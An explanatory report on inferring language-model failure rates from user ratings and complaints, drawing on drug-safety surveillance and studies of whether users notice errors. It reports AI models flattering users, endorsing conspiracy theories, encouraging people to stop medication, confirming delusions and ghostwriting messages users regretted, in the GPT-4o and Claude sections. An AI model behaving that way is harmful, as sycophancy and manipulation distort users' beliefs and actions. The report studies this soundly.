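# Inferring language-model failure rates from user reports and complaints

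## What a user report counts and what it misses

It is hard to work out from complaints how often a language model fails, because many people who get a wrong answer don't pursue it. Some never notice the error, and others notice it and move on. *New sources of inaccuracy* (Shao, 2025) describes a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misled a customer about bereavement fares, with legal consequences, but that customer did pursue the matter.

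A *failure* is an answer or action by a language model that is factually wrong, harmful, or not what the user asked for. Hallucinations, meaning plausible statements that are false or unsupported, are one kind. The *occurrence rate* is the number of failures divided by the number of responses, whether or not anyone noticed the failures. A *user report* is any signal a user deliberately sends about a failure, from a thumbs-down click to a written account of an injury.

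A hypothetical company's assistant gives 1,000,000 answers in a month, and users press the thumbs-down button under 4,000 of them. The company wants to know how many answers were wrong. Dividing gives 0.4%, which is the share of answers that users marked down. This equals the share of wrong answers only if users notice and report every failure and never report a good answer, or if the unreported failures and mistaken reports happen to cancel out.

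### Who receives which report

A thumbs-down takes the user one click. It applies to a single response, often comes without a reason, and is normally visible only to the company that runs the product. A support ticket takes longer to write and holds more detail. It goes to a help desk, and if that help desk belongs to a business that built its own product on the model, the model's developer may never hear of the complaint. App reviews are public, but they rate the app as a whole and need not mention any particular answer. *My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo et al., 2025) collected about 3 million reviews from 90 AI apps to look for complaints about hallucination. Incident reports are accounts of harm sent to organizations that collect them, and they may be published in a public database such as the AI Incident Database.

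Who collects the reports matters as much as their form. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose a standing system through which the public could report problems with a given AI product. They sort the possible collectors by their relation to the product. The collector may be the company that operates it (OpenAI for ChatGPT), an organisation that uses it as a client (a hospital gathering clinicians' notes on software that writes up medical visits), or an outside body such as a government agency or a nonprofit. They know of no such public system in mainstream use for AI. Incident databases come closest, but their entries are typically news events involving any AI system, rather than single wrong answers.

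No reporting channel filters out mistaken reports. A user may press thumbs-down on a correct answer because they didn't like it or had the facts wrong. A *confirmed report* is a user report that a reviewer has checked and found to describe a real failure.

### Waiting for reports and going to look

Regulators of drugs and medical devices have dealt with the same kind of data for decades. By its own figures, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 6 million reports a year across seven databases before it began to merge them into a single system, launched on March 11, 2026. Most of this is *passive surveillance*, which means waiting for people to report problems and counting the reports. In drug safety the usual name is spontaneous reporting. ICH's *Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2004), a guideline shared by drug regulators in the European Union, Japan and the United States,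 defines a spontaneous report as an unsolicited communication from a health professional or a consumer about a suspected reaction, outside any study or organised data collection.

*Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (National Academies, 2011) classes a reporting system as active only if the regulator itself looks for events. The FDA's device reporting is therefore passive, even though manufacturers, importers and hospitals are legally required to report, because the agency analyses the reports it receives from them and from patients and clinicians, who report voluntarily. The scheme that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends for AI would also be passive, whether reporters are mandated or voluntary, although the report describes adverse event reporting as "proactive".

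*Active surveillance* means looking for problems in a defined group or sample, whether or not anyone reported them. A regulator can send a questionnaire to every patient who fills a prescription, or review all the medical records at chosen hospitals. Since 2016 the FDA has run the full version of Sentinel, a system that searches health data from many sources for signs of harm from medical products.

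Regulators keep both spontaneous reports and active surveillance because each makes up for weaknesses in the other. Anyone, anywhere, can send a spontaneous report about anything, and ICH credits these reports with alerting companies to rare reactions that clinical trials had missed. Active surveillance can count cases against a known number of patients, but the chosen sites cover few people, cost more and may not resemble the rest of the country. The FDA describes Sentinel as a complement to its existing tools, not a replacement.

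Something similar happened with language models in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users began to post that it flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. About a week later OpenAI withdrew the update. Dai and colleagues take the episode as evidence that reports reveal problems nobody thought to test for, which seems right. They also point out that reporting worked here because the fault affected almost everyone and made for funny or alarming posts. A dull failure that affected a small group of users would not have spread like that.

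User reports can reveal a problem without showing how often it occurs. In its guide to device reports, *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, the FDA rules out using the reports to work out how often an event happens. People under-report events, reports contain inaccuracies, nobody has verified that the device caused the event, and the agency does not know how often people use the device. The FDA's questions and answers on drug reports add that publicity affects what people send in and that a consumer and a manufacturer sometimes both report the same event. Similarly, *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 accounts from people who came forward about mental-health harms they linked to chatbots, and it presents the results as preliminary safety signals, with no estimate of prevalence.

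### The reporting chain

Two things have to happen between a failure and a report: the user has to notice the failure, and then has to do something about it. Let N be the number of responses and p the occurrence rate. Let d be the *noticing probability*, the chance that the user recognises a failure that has occurred, and r the *reporting probability*, the chance that a user who has noticed a failure reports it. Users also report answers that were fine, at a rate f. Then

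expected reports = N·p·d·r + N·(1 − p)·f

N·p·d·r is the number of real failures that users notice and report, and the rest of the formula is the number of mistaken reports. Suppose the true values for the invented company are those in this table.

| Quantity | Calculation | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | N | 1,000,000 |
| Failures | N·p, with p = 3.2% | 32,000 |
| Failures that users notice | 32,000 × d, with d = 25% | 8,000 |
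| Failures that users report | 8,000 × r, with r = 25% | 2,000 |
| Reports on answers that were fine | 968,000 × f, with f ≈ 0.21% | 2,000 |
| All thumbs-downs | 2,000 + 2,000 | 4,000 |

The company divided thumbs-downs by total answers and got a failure rate of 0.4%, but the actual rate is eight times that, or 3.2%. Although users give a thumbs-down to only about one good answer in 484, good answers outnumber failures thirty to one, so these mistakes make up half of all thumbs-downs.

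If reviewers correctly sort all 4,000 reports, they will confirm 2,000. The *reporting fraction*, the share of all failures that end as confirmed reports, is 2,000 / 32,000, or 6.25%. The *underreporting rate* is the remaining 93.75%. The *underreporting multiplier* is one divided by the reporting fraction, here 16, and multiplying the 2,000 confirmed reports by 16 gives the 32,000 failures. The multiplier applies only to confirmed reports. Applying it to the raw 4,000 would give 64,000 failures, twice the true number.

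Epidemiologists do the same calculation for infectious diseases, where health agencies hear of only some infections. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, Gibbons, Mangen and colleagues (2014) give an example in which 90% of infections cause symptoms, 60% of people with symptoms see a doctor, and doctors or laboratories report 55% of those cases. The corresponding multipliers are 1.1, 1.7 and 1.8, and their product gives about 3.4 infections for every reported case. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* also uses a multiplier of 1/x at each level, where x is the probability that a case passes to the next one. In the invented deployment, noticing and reporting each have a multiplier of 4, for a combined multiplier of 16. Gibbons and colleagues use "underreporting" only for cases that reach a doctor and go no further,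 whereas the underreporting rate defined above includes every loss along the chain, including failures that nobody noticed.

The analogy is looser for failures that go unnoticed. In their illustration, only 10% of infections have no symptoms, and the patient usually knows that something is wrong. With chatbots, the unnoticed share may be far larger. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined failed conversations and found no overt sign of trouble from the user in 79% of them, though a user can also notice a failure and keep quiet.

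The calculation so far goes from known probabilities to expected reports. The company has to work backwards, and the formula has too many unknowns for that, because the company knows N and the 4,000 thumbs-downs but not p, d, r or f. If only 0.8% of answers failed, users noticed half of those failures and they reported half of what they noticed, there would also be 2,000 real reports. A 20% failure rate with d and r at 10% each gives the same number. With 2,000 mistaken reports added, all three companies would see 4,000 thumbs-downs, even though one company's model would fail twenty-five times as often as another's.

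Reviewing the reports gives the company only a lower bound on the occurrence rate. Once the company knows that 2,000 are real, p·d·r equals 0.2%, and because neither d nor r can exceed 100%, the occurrence rate must be at least 0.2%. To narrow the range further, the company needs information from outside the reports, such as an *audit sample*, a random sample of responses that somebody checks for failures regardless of what users reported.

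A multiplier also doesn't stay fixed after it is measured. If a newspaper runs a story about the assistant's mistakes and r doubles to 50%, the 8,000 noticed failures yield 4,000 reports instead of 2,000. Total thumbs-downs rise from 4,000 to 6,000, although the model has not changed. *Stimulated reporting* is a rise in reports caused by publicity, a warning or an easier form rather than by more failures. ICH uses the term more narrowly, for deliberate efforts to encourage reports, and concludes that the resulting data can yield a reporting rate but not an accurate incidence rate.

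### Units and denominators

The 3.2% figure is a share of responses, and the same 32,000 failures give different rates when the company counts something else. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each answer makes ten factual claims and each failed answer contains exactly one false claim. Then 0.32% of claims are false. If each conversation has four answers, each user receives twenty in the month, and failures occur at random, then about 12% of conversations contain at least one failure and about 48% of users encounter at least one. In practice, failures probably cluster in hard subjects and with particular users, which would lower the shares of conversations and users affected, but not to anywhere near 3.2% unless the clustering were extreme.

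A company could truthfully publish any of the four numbers, so a failure rate is close to useless unless its unit is stated. Potts and Sudhof count by conversation, but 63% of their conversations contain only one user message, so their unit is closer to a single response than "conversation" suggests. User reports also mix units. A thumbs-down applies to one response, a ticket may cover a week of trouble, and an account of a delusion that grew over months of chatting may not contain any single answer that a reviewer would mark as the failure. The person is probably the sensible unit for that kind of harm.

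Calculating a failure rate requires a denominator as well as a count of reports. The FDA can count the reports that mention a device, but according to the National Academies, most device programmes lack reliable information on how many devices are in use. Our invented company knows that it gave 1,000,000 answers. Outsiders who work from public complaints do not have that number, and they tend to divide by whatever number they do have.

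Massenon and colleagues filtered 3 million app reviews by keyword, first for mentions of AI and then for phrases such as "made up" or "makes no sense", which left about 20,000. An algorithm picked out the 1,000 most promising, and two researchers read them and confirmed 350 as reports of hallucination. The published prevalence is about 1.75% among reviews already flagged as relevant to AI errors. That matches 350 divided by 20,000, which would treat the 19,000 unread reviews as containing no further reports. Dividing by the 1,000 reviews that were read gives 35%, and dividing by all 3 million gives about 0.01%. None of these is the share of answers that contained a hallucination. Calculating that share would require the number of answers the 90 apps gave, which nobody outside the companies knows. The paper's classification of complaints by type does not depend on the number of answers and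 is more reliable.

### Why the occurrence rate matters

Anyone deciding what to fix first needs to know how bad each kind of failure is and how often it happens. ICH similarly asks drug makers to give the most detail on reactions that are serious or frequent, with evidence on severity, frequency, reversibility and the groups at risk. Gibbons and colleagues write that agencies setting priorities from disease statistics need to adjust reported counts for missed cases, and that the right multiplier often differs by disease, country, age and sex.

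That last point also applies to language models. Suppose the 32,000 hypothetical failures were of two kinds. In 8,000 of them, the assistant answered a question the user hadn't asked. Users noticed 6,400 of these and reported 1,600. The other 24,000 were confident factual errors, of which users noticed 1,600 and reported 400. The totals are still 8,000 noticed and 2,000 reported, and the overall multiplier is still 16, but it is 5 for the misread questions and 60 for the factual errors. Misread questions outnumber factual errors four to one in the confirmed reports, so a team that began with the most reported problem would start with them, although factual errors are three times as common and, for someone asking about a drug dose, much more dangerous.

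## Which failures users notice

In the last example, users noticed 80% of the misread questions and fewer than 7% of the confident factual errors. Those percentages were hypothetical, and real ones are scarce because conversation logs don't record what users thought. Researchers indirectly estimate how often users notice failures. Some search logs for signs that a user reacted to a failure, and others show people wrong answers and check who catches them.

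Asking users reveals little about failure rates because people can't count the errors they missed. In a survey for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One participant wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The 18% could be careful users, light users or people who believed the errors they read.

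### Failed conversations without a complaint

Potts and Sudhof, whose figure of 79% came up earlier, used logs from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users got free access to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4, and in return agreed to have their conversations published without names. Potts and Sudhof kept the English conversations, removed immediate refusals and anything that WildChat's metadata marked as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable, and randomly sampled 100,000 of the rest.

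Language models labelled the conversations in two stages. First, three models (Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4) checked each conversation for 63 signals, such as a factual error by the assistant or an expression of frustration by the user. Then Opus 4.6 read a short report of the signals the three had found, but not the conversation itself, and decided whether a failure had occurred. It labelled a failure *visible* if the user noticed and reacted, for instance by correcting the model, complaining or repeating the request, and *invisible* if the user "did not catch it or react to it". *Mixed* conversations contained both kinds of failure.

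Opus marked 62,557 conversations as failed: 7,632 visible (12%), 49,368 invisible (79%) and 5,557 mixed (9%). It also sorted the invisible and mixed ones into eight patterns, which can overlap. The three most common patterns each occur more often than all the visible failures combined. In a "walkaway", the user stops writing although the problem remains unsolved. In a "silent mismatch", the assistant gives a plausible answer to a question the user didn't ask, and the user doesn't object. In a "confidence trap", the assistant is wrong with complete confidence and the user accepts it. In other patterns, the conversation drifts off the user's goal, the assistant repeats itself despite corrections, or it contradicts itself without acknowledging it.

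In WildChat, users often accepted an answer to the wrong question, or at least left no record of objecting. This silent mismatch casts doubt on the example of the invented company, whose users caught most of the misread questions.

Users also notice failures more in some subjects than in others. Potts and Sudhof compared how often each kind of failure occurred in each subject with how often it would occur if the two were unrelated. Of the ten most common subjects, software development had the strongest association with visible failure. That makes sense, since a programmer can run the code and see it break. Potts and Sudhof add that programmers are often experts and are inclined to talk back. Creative writing was strongly associated with silent mismatches, and factual subjects with confidence traps. The paper warns that this measure exaggerates small differences, and the contrasts are weaker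 in the plain percentages. Still, a company that sorted its complaints by subject would probably overestimate how often its model fails at programming relative to other subjects.

### Silence and not noticing

A user who sees that an answer is wrong, gives up and opens a search engine leaves the same log as a user who believes the answer. The definition of "invisible" covers both, so subtracting 79% from 100% does not give the probability that a user notices a failure. The most common pattern, the walkaway, also covers both, and some of the people who walked away may have got what they needed.

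If the labels are right, users noticed at least one failure in the visible and mixed conversations, which make up 21% of failed conversations. The probability of noticing a failure, counted by conversation, is then at least 21%, but the logs don't give an upper limit.

The length of the conversations drives much of the 79%. Most of these conversations contain only one user message, and a user who never writes again cannot correct the assistant in the log. Among conversations with more than one user message, the invisible share falls to 50%. Potts and Sudhof take this to mean that single-message conversations don't account for most of the invisible failures. The arithmetic seems to point the other way. Suppose that every single-message failure was invisible. For the overall share to reach 79%, those conversations would have to supply 58% of all failures:

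0.58 × 100% + 0.42 × 50% = 79%

Counted this way, single-message conversations supply about 73% of the invisible failures, and the share would be higher if some single-message failures were visible. This assumes that the 50%, like the 79%, is a share of failed conversations. So for most invisible failures, the only evidence that the user missed the failure is that they didn't send a second message.

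The 50% is also an imperfect estimate. Users who spot a mistake have a reason to write again, so longer conversations probably contain more than their share of noticed failures.

The results also depend on the definition of failure, which is so broad that 63% of conversations count as failures. The problem signals include answering without asking for clarification, making a silent assumption and delivering more than the user requested. A user who is happy with a longer answer than necessary hasn't overlooked anything, so counting such cases as failures inflates the share that users seem to miss. The definition given earlier would exclude some of these cases.

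The other choice is to rely on models as judges. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of conversations when both worked from the signal reports, and on 86% when both read the conversations. Potts and Sudhof chose the first method because the agreement was higher, but some of that agreement comes from both models reading the same summary. Agreement on the underlying signals was weaker. For factual errors, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement at the level of chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.49. Two models can also agree and both be wrong. The 79% is useful as a rough description of how rarely users complain inside a chat, but it is little evidence of what they believed.

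### The same prompts and newer models

WildChat's conversations are more than two years old, so Potts and Sudhof checked whether their results would hold for better models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 answer the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations. With the same labelling method, the failure rate fell from 41.7% for the old answers to under 10% for the new ones. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible.

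No user saw the new answers, though. Each record ends with a newer model's reply to a prompt from 2023 or 2024, so nobody could have reacted, and "invisible" here means only "failed". The persistence of invisible failures in this test is therefore not evidence of whether people would notice newer models' mistakes.

The drop in the failure rate is more informative, but it may be overstated because three of the four models that wrote the new answers also labelled them. Potts and Sudhof argue that their labels for the old conversations are reliable because the labelling models were far more capable than the models in WildChat. Opus 4.6 has no such advantage when it judges its own answers. If a model answers wrongly because it has a fact wrong, it will tend to miss the same mistake as a judge. The true failure rate could well be above 10%.

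The 41.7% failure rate for single-message conversations is also hard to reconcile with the 63% total. If that rate held throughout the sample of 100,000, longer conversations would have had to fail about 98% of the time. More likely, the 2,000 conversations were easier than average, or the labels came out differently in the second run.

The signals that fell most between the old answers and Sonnet's were those a user can see at a glance. Answers that drifted off topic went from 74 to 0, and stalled conversations from 167 to 8. Silent assumptions, which are harder to spot, fell only from 316 to 199. If obvious failures disappear first, the average probability that a user notices a failure falls as models improve, and reports drop faster than failures do. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from one model and 2,000 prompts, and outright malfunctions rose from 30 to 69. Potts and Sudhof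 suggest that users' expectations may have grown, but this comparison reused the old prompts.

### Catching planted and real errors

In an experiment, the researcher knows where the error is and can count who finds it. But participants are usually there to judge answers, or at least know that someone is watching, while ordinary users want to book a flight or finish an essay. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of this research, cites earlier work which found that people seldom ask themselves whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to. Most of the detection rates below are therefore probably higher than those in everyday use.

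In *VArsity* (2025), 30 power-engineering students with relevant training were asked to find three real errors that ChatGPT o1 had made in a textbook-style problem. Eleven students found all three, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. That is 50 of a possible 90 detections, or 56%. One student first solved the problem alone, got the same wrong answer as ChatGPT, and then didn't know how to go on.

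Experts also miss errors they aren't looking for. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts evaluated a model's answers to scholarly questions. Without prompting, only one to three of them mentioned any particular type of hallucination. They mostly missed even invented citation details, and one caught an error only because it was in the expert's own name. When they used a checklist of error types, hallucinations were among the errors they identified most often. Their knowledge hadn't changed, so the chance of noticing an error evidently depends on what people have in mind as they read.

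In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how much the general public believes wrong answers. They showed 560 Americans nine questions each, and each question came with an answer that was correct, slightly wrong (a "minor hallucination") or badly wrong (a "major" one). Participants rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5, then rated the model as a whole at the end. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw three Google results per question, and a third ran the search themselves.

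| Search results | Correct answers | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | The model overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 | 3.55 |
| Shown beside the answer | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 | 3.34 |
| Found by the participant | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 | 3.33 |

Without search results, people rated a minor hallucination only about a third of a point below a correct answer and a major one at the middle of the scale. Search results helped, but the average rating for minor hallucinations stayed above the midpoint, even though about nine in ten searches turned up a correct answer. We can't calculate the share of errors people noticed from these averages, but they show how much the size of an error matters.

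All three groups saw the same answers, but the last column shows that the groups with search results thought less of the model. A company that adds source links to its assistant may therefore get more thumbs-downs even if the model fails as often as before. This resembles stimulated reporting, except that reports rise because users notice more failures.

#### Expertise

Studies in medicine suggest that experience helps users notice model errors, but far from reliably. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six emergency physicians edited notes that a model had drafted. An audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. One fabrication and six physicians are too few to estimate a rate, but the error was real and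 the physicians were doing something close to their normal work.

The same audit found six omissions. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, reports evidence that omissions may be especially hard to catch because the reader has to notice what is missing. In the emergency study they may not have mattered much, since physicians writing by hand left out the same items in 21 of 36 notes. *For the record* also reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking the draft was part of those reviewers' job, which is rarely true of someone chatting with an assistant.

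Errors in a model's advice can mislead doctors and medical students. A summary in NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of AI training, worked on six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o's suggestions. Physicians who received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received suggestions without planted errors. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 111 novice medical students, in which misleading explanations lowered accuracy and correct explanations brought no significant improvement over no explanation.

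These trials measure *reliance*, or whether the advice changed the decision. Blanchard and colleagues point out that nearly all studies in this area do the same, and that reliance differs from doubting an answer or checking it. A doctor can doubt a suggestion and follow it anyway, or reject it without finding the error. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 participants did a quiz, an article summary and a trip plan with a model whose answers contained planted misinformation. According to Blanchard and colleagues, those who relied most on the model tended to copy whole paragraphs and skip the initial reading, and sometimes accepted false information after hesitating over it. Those who hesitated had noticed something, but they would probably not have reported it.

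#### Fluency and warnings

Wrong answers are hard to notice partly because they are as fluent as right ones. In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), programming students judged whether ChatGPT's comments on code were correct, and struggled unless both the comments and the code were simple. Some students seem to have judged the writing, either finding wrong comments "perfect" or distrusting the comments from the start because they seemed confusing.

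Explanations can make users more likely to accept wrong answers. In a preregistered experiment by Kim and colleagues (2025), adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Source links, and visible inconsistencies within the explanation, reduced reliance on the wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues, who review the experiment, suspect that an explanation makes an answer feel complete but no easier to check, whereas a link makes checking easier.

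The most common remedy is a line under the chat box warning that the model can make mistakes. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which that warning made no difference to how medical students took diagnostic advice. In a study of 400 people, Bo and colleagues (2025) tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and a format that only implied the answer. Each reduced over-reliance in some settings, but participants generally got no better at telling good advice from bad.

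In an earlier experiment, Nahar and colleagues (2024) found that warnings helped people tell hallucinations from correct answers. That experiment was closer to pure detection than the medical one. More specific information seems to work better. Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told participants where a particular system tended to fail, and the participants got better at detecting errors in three domains. A general disclaimer probably does little to help people notice failures once they have seen it a hundred times, though nobody seems to have measured that.

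### Answers that users like

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found in *Who's in Charge?* that some users give a thumbs-up to conversations that may be harming them. For anyone counting complaints, this is worse than users who notice nothing and send nothing.

Sharma and three colleagues, two of the four at Anthropic, searched conversations with Claude for *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation distorts the user's beliefs, leaves them with moral judgments that aren't really their own, or leads them to act against their values. In severe cases, Claude agreed that a user was the target of a conspiracy, called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages word for word for the user to send. The most common severe type, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in only 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

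The analysis of ratings used more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 classified the potential for harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than the overall average, and this held across subjects.

Users rated these conversations higher than average, which suggests that the conversations didn't strike them as bad. This doesn't prove that users prefer harmful answers. "Potential" is a judgment about risk, and Opus's ratings only loosely matched human ones (over 95% fell within one level of the human rating on a four-level scale). The thumbs-up also applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

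Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened. Where users had acted on the advice or adopted the assistant's moral judgments, the share of thumbs-ups was substantially below average. Some had sent messages drafted by the assistant and wrote afterwards that they regretted it at once, or that "it wasn't me". The method partly explains this result, because the classifier used expressions of regret as one sign of such cases. Still, these users rated the conversation lower once they saw the harm.

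Where users had adopted false beliefs, the share of thumbs-up ratings stayed above average. Most of these users, some of whom had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, still expressed belief and no regret. People who don't realize that the assistant helped them form a false belief have no reason to complain about it.

#### A rising trend without an explanation

In the same feedback data, moderate and severe cases became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but it took place over several months, which a new model alone wouldn't explain. Conversations about relationships and other high-risk subjects became more common, but the rate of moderate and severe cases also rose within those subjects.

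Sharma and colleagues can't determine what caused the rise, because their data cover only people who chose to rate a conversation. Users may have become more vulnerable or more willing to talk about their vulnerability, or the people who leave ratings may have changed. The last possibility can raise the share of worrying conversations even if their number stays the same. Suppose that 1,000 users each rate a conversation in a month, and 20 of those conversations (2%) are worrying. A better model then makes fewer simple mistakes, so 500 people who would have pressed thumbs-down over them don't leave a rating. The same 20 conversations now make up 4% of the ratings.

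### Harm that users recognise later

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down usually records what the user thought within minutes of the answer, but many harms take longer to show. For example, someone who follows bad advice about a lease might only find out weeks later, when the landlord's lawyer writes. By then, the user may not remember which answer was at fault or think of telling the company.

Sharma and colleagues looked for harm that had already happened. They found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had taken actions they regretted in 0.018%, and they treat both rates as probable lower bounds. Their method examined one conversation at a time, so it could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation and expressed it there.

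Sometimes someone other than the user notices a failure first. Blanchard and colleagues list court cases in the United States and Canada in which lawyers used a model and filed documents without noticing that it had made up citations. These errors are recorded in court rulings, but the AI company's feedback data may still show a satisfied customer or nothing at all.

Delayed reports also distort the reporting-chain calculation, which compares one month's reports with the same month's answers. A complaint made in June about an answer from March is counted in the wrong month and possibly attributed to the wrong version of the model.

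### Where the multiplier stops working

The underreporting multiplier grows without limit as the noticing probability d approaches zero. Suppose a failure that users almost never recognise happens 5,000 times a month, and one in 5,000 cases leads to a confirmed report. The correct multiplier is 5,000, and the company can expect one report a month. If reports arrive independently, there is a 37% chance of no report in a given month, a 37% chance of one, an 18% chance of two and an 8% chance of three or more. Even with the correct multiplier, the company would estimate 0 failures in a month with no reports and 10,000 in a month with two, while the true number stayed at 5,000.

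In practice the company wouldn't know the right multiplier. An experiment with 30 students or 44 physicians can almost never distinguish a noticing probability of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, yet the resulting estimates differ by a factor of two. When the noticing probability is zero, there are no reports, so no multiplier can recover the failure rate.

Flattery and false reassurance are harder still to detect, because users can rate these conversations higher than average. Suppose 70% of all rated conversations get a thumbs-up, but 85% do among 200 in which the assistant confirmed a user's delusion. Those 200 conversations produce 30 thumbs-downs, compared with 60 for an average group of the same size. A team that worked through topics from the highest thumbs-down rate to the lowest would reach these conversations last. If the team then fixed the problem and the ratings returned to average, the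 number of thumbs-downs would double.

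## How many noticed failures are reported

A user who spots a wrong answer can press thumbs-down, write to the company, argue with the assistant or close the window. Companies rarely publish how many users do each. The few published rates of rating-button use are around 1–2%, but some are per answer, some per conversation and some per user, so estimating the reporting probability r from them takes some work.

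### Ratings in deployed assistants

The most detailed figures come from Google. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied the logs of Cider Chat, Google's coding assistant for its own developers, which has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons for each response. From more than 10,000 users, they randomly picked 372 who had made more than ten requests in nine weeks of spring 2025. These developers sent about 36,000 messages in 6,300 conversations. They rated about 200 answers (0.6%) in about 120 conversations (2%). Both percentages include thumbs-ups.

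Neither percentage is r, because most of the answers were presumably fine and gave developers no reason to complain. To calculate r, we would have to divide by the number of failures that developers noticed, which the logs don't record. As a rough substitute, we can use the sentiment of each follow-up message, which Nam and colleagues had a language model judge, assuming that a developer who writes "this doesn't work" is commenting on the previous answer. The model judged about 7% of all messages negative and 1% positive, or roughly 2,900 reactions in total. Only 32 of the answers that drew those reactions, about 1%, also had a rating, so developers who expressed annoyance in a message almost never rated the answer too.

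This 1% is a shaky estimate of r. Someone who has just typed a complaint into the chat has less reason to also click thumbs-down, and a negative message may only ask for a change. The other 170 or so ratings went to answers that drew a neutral message or none, and some of those were probably complaints too. But even if all 200 ratings were thumbs-downs on real failures, and developers had noticed only the 2,500 or so failures they wrote about negatively, r would be only 8%.

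The invented company had an r of 25%, which now looks far too high. Its users noticed 8,000 failures, so with r at 8% they would send 640 real reports instead of 2,000, and the underreporting multiplier would rise from 16 to 50. With r at 1%, they would send 80, and the multiplier would be 400.

Ratings are about as rare in medicine. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) examines an assistant built into the electronic health records of an academic medical centre, where only 1.6% of users gave explicit feedback. The researchers trained a model to predict, before the assistant answered, whether the user would reject the answer. It scored 0.719 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding the user's profession and department, and which language model was answering, raised the score by 16.3% over a version that had only the text of the query. The assistant may have failed more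 often in some departments, or staff there may have complained more readily, and the ratings alone can't show which.

Figures are harder to find for customer service. Nobody seems to have published the share of chatbot failures that lead to a support ticket. *What sentiment analysis can't see* (2026) covers 70,000 support conversations, but its satisfaction scores, from 1 to 5, are estimated from the text, not entered by customers.

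Ratings are also more often positive than written reactions. In Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations, 75.7% of the ratings in the October 2024 sample were thumbs-ups, and 73.4% in November. In Google's logs, negative messages outnumbered positive ones by about seven to one. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and explains that satisfied users often just end the conversation. A company that used its share of thumbs-ups as a success rate would wrongly conclude that about three in four answers are good, and one that compared praise with criticism in the chat would wrongly conclude that most are bad, because both calculations leave out nearly all the answers.

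### Why users stay silent

For *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied Claude, interviewed 16 people for half an hour each about what they do when a chatbot goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users at technology companies and universities. The other five, who included school teachers and retired people, mostly asked for things like clothing recommendations and medical help. The researchers mainly use "feedback" to mean telling the assistant what was wrong, so the interviews are better evidence about corrections in the chat than about feedback buttons.

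The main obstacle for the five inexperienced users was not knowing that they could give feedback. One told the interviewers, "I didn't know it was possible", and three others said much the same. Another said that ChatGPT "never asked me to".

The experienced users knew they could object but had quicker options. Eight of the eleven said they often just sent the request again, and one put this down to "sheer laziness". Others restarted the conversation, tried a different company's model, or accepted a mediocre answer and fixed it by hand. One stopped giving feedback after the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice. Another dropped the task if it wasn't working within 15 or 20 minutes. None of these responses to a noticed failure produces a user report.

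Some participants knew what they wanted but lacked the words for it, or found it hard to explain why an answer was bad. A thumbs-down needs no explanation, but then the company doesn't learn the reason. Other participants had stopped expecting a result. One said that the assistant apologised and then repeated the same answer. Users also have to check citations before they can report a bad one, and several participants said they only took a quick look when they were short of time.

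Sharma, Zhang and colleagues cite research from organisational psychology in which people give detailed feedback only when they expect the benefit to outweigh the time, mental effort and social downsides. On that view, it is surprising that anyone presses thumbs-down, because although the click takes little effort, it normally doesn't improve the answer on the screen, and any later improvement comes months afterwards and benefits other people. Nam and colleagues similarly attribute the sparse ratings at Google to developers' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

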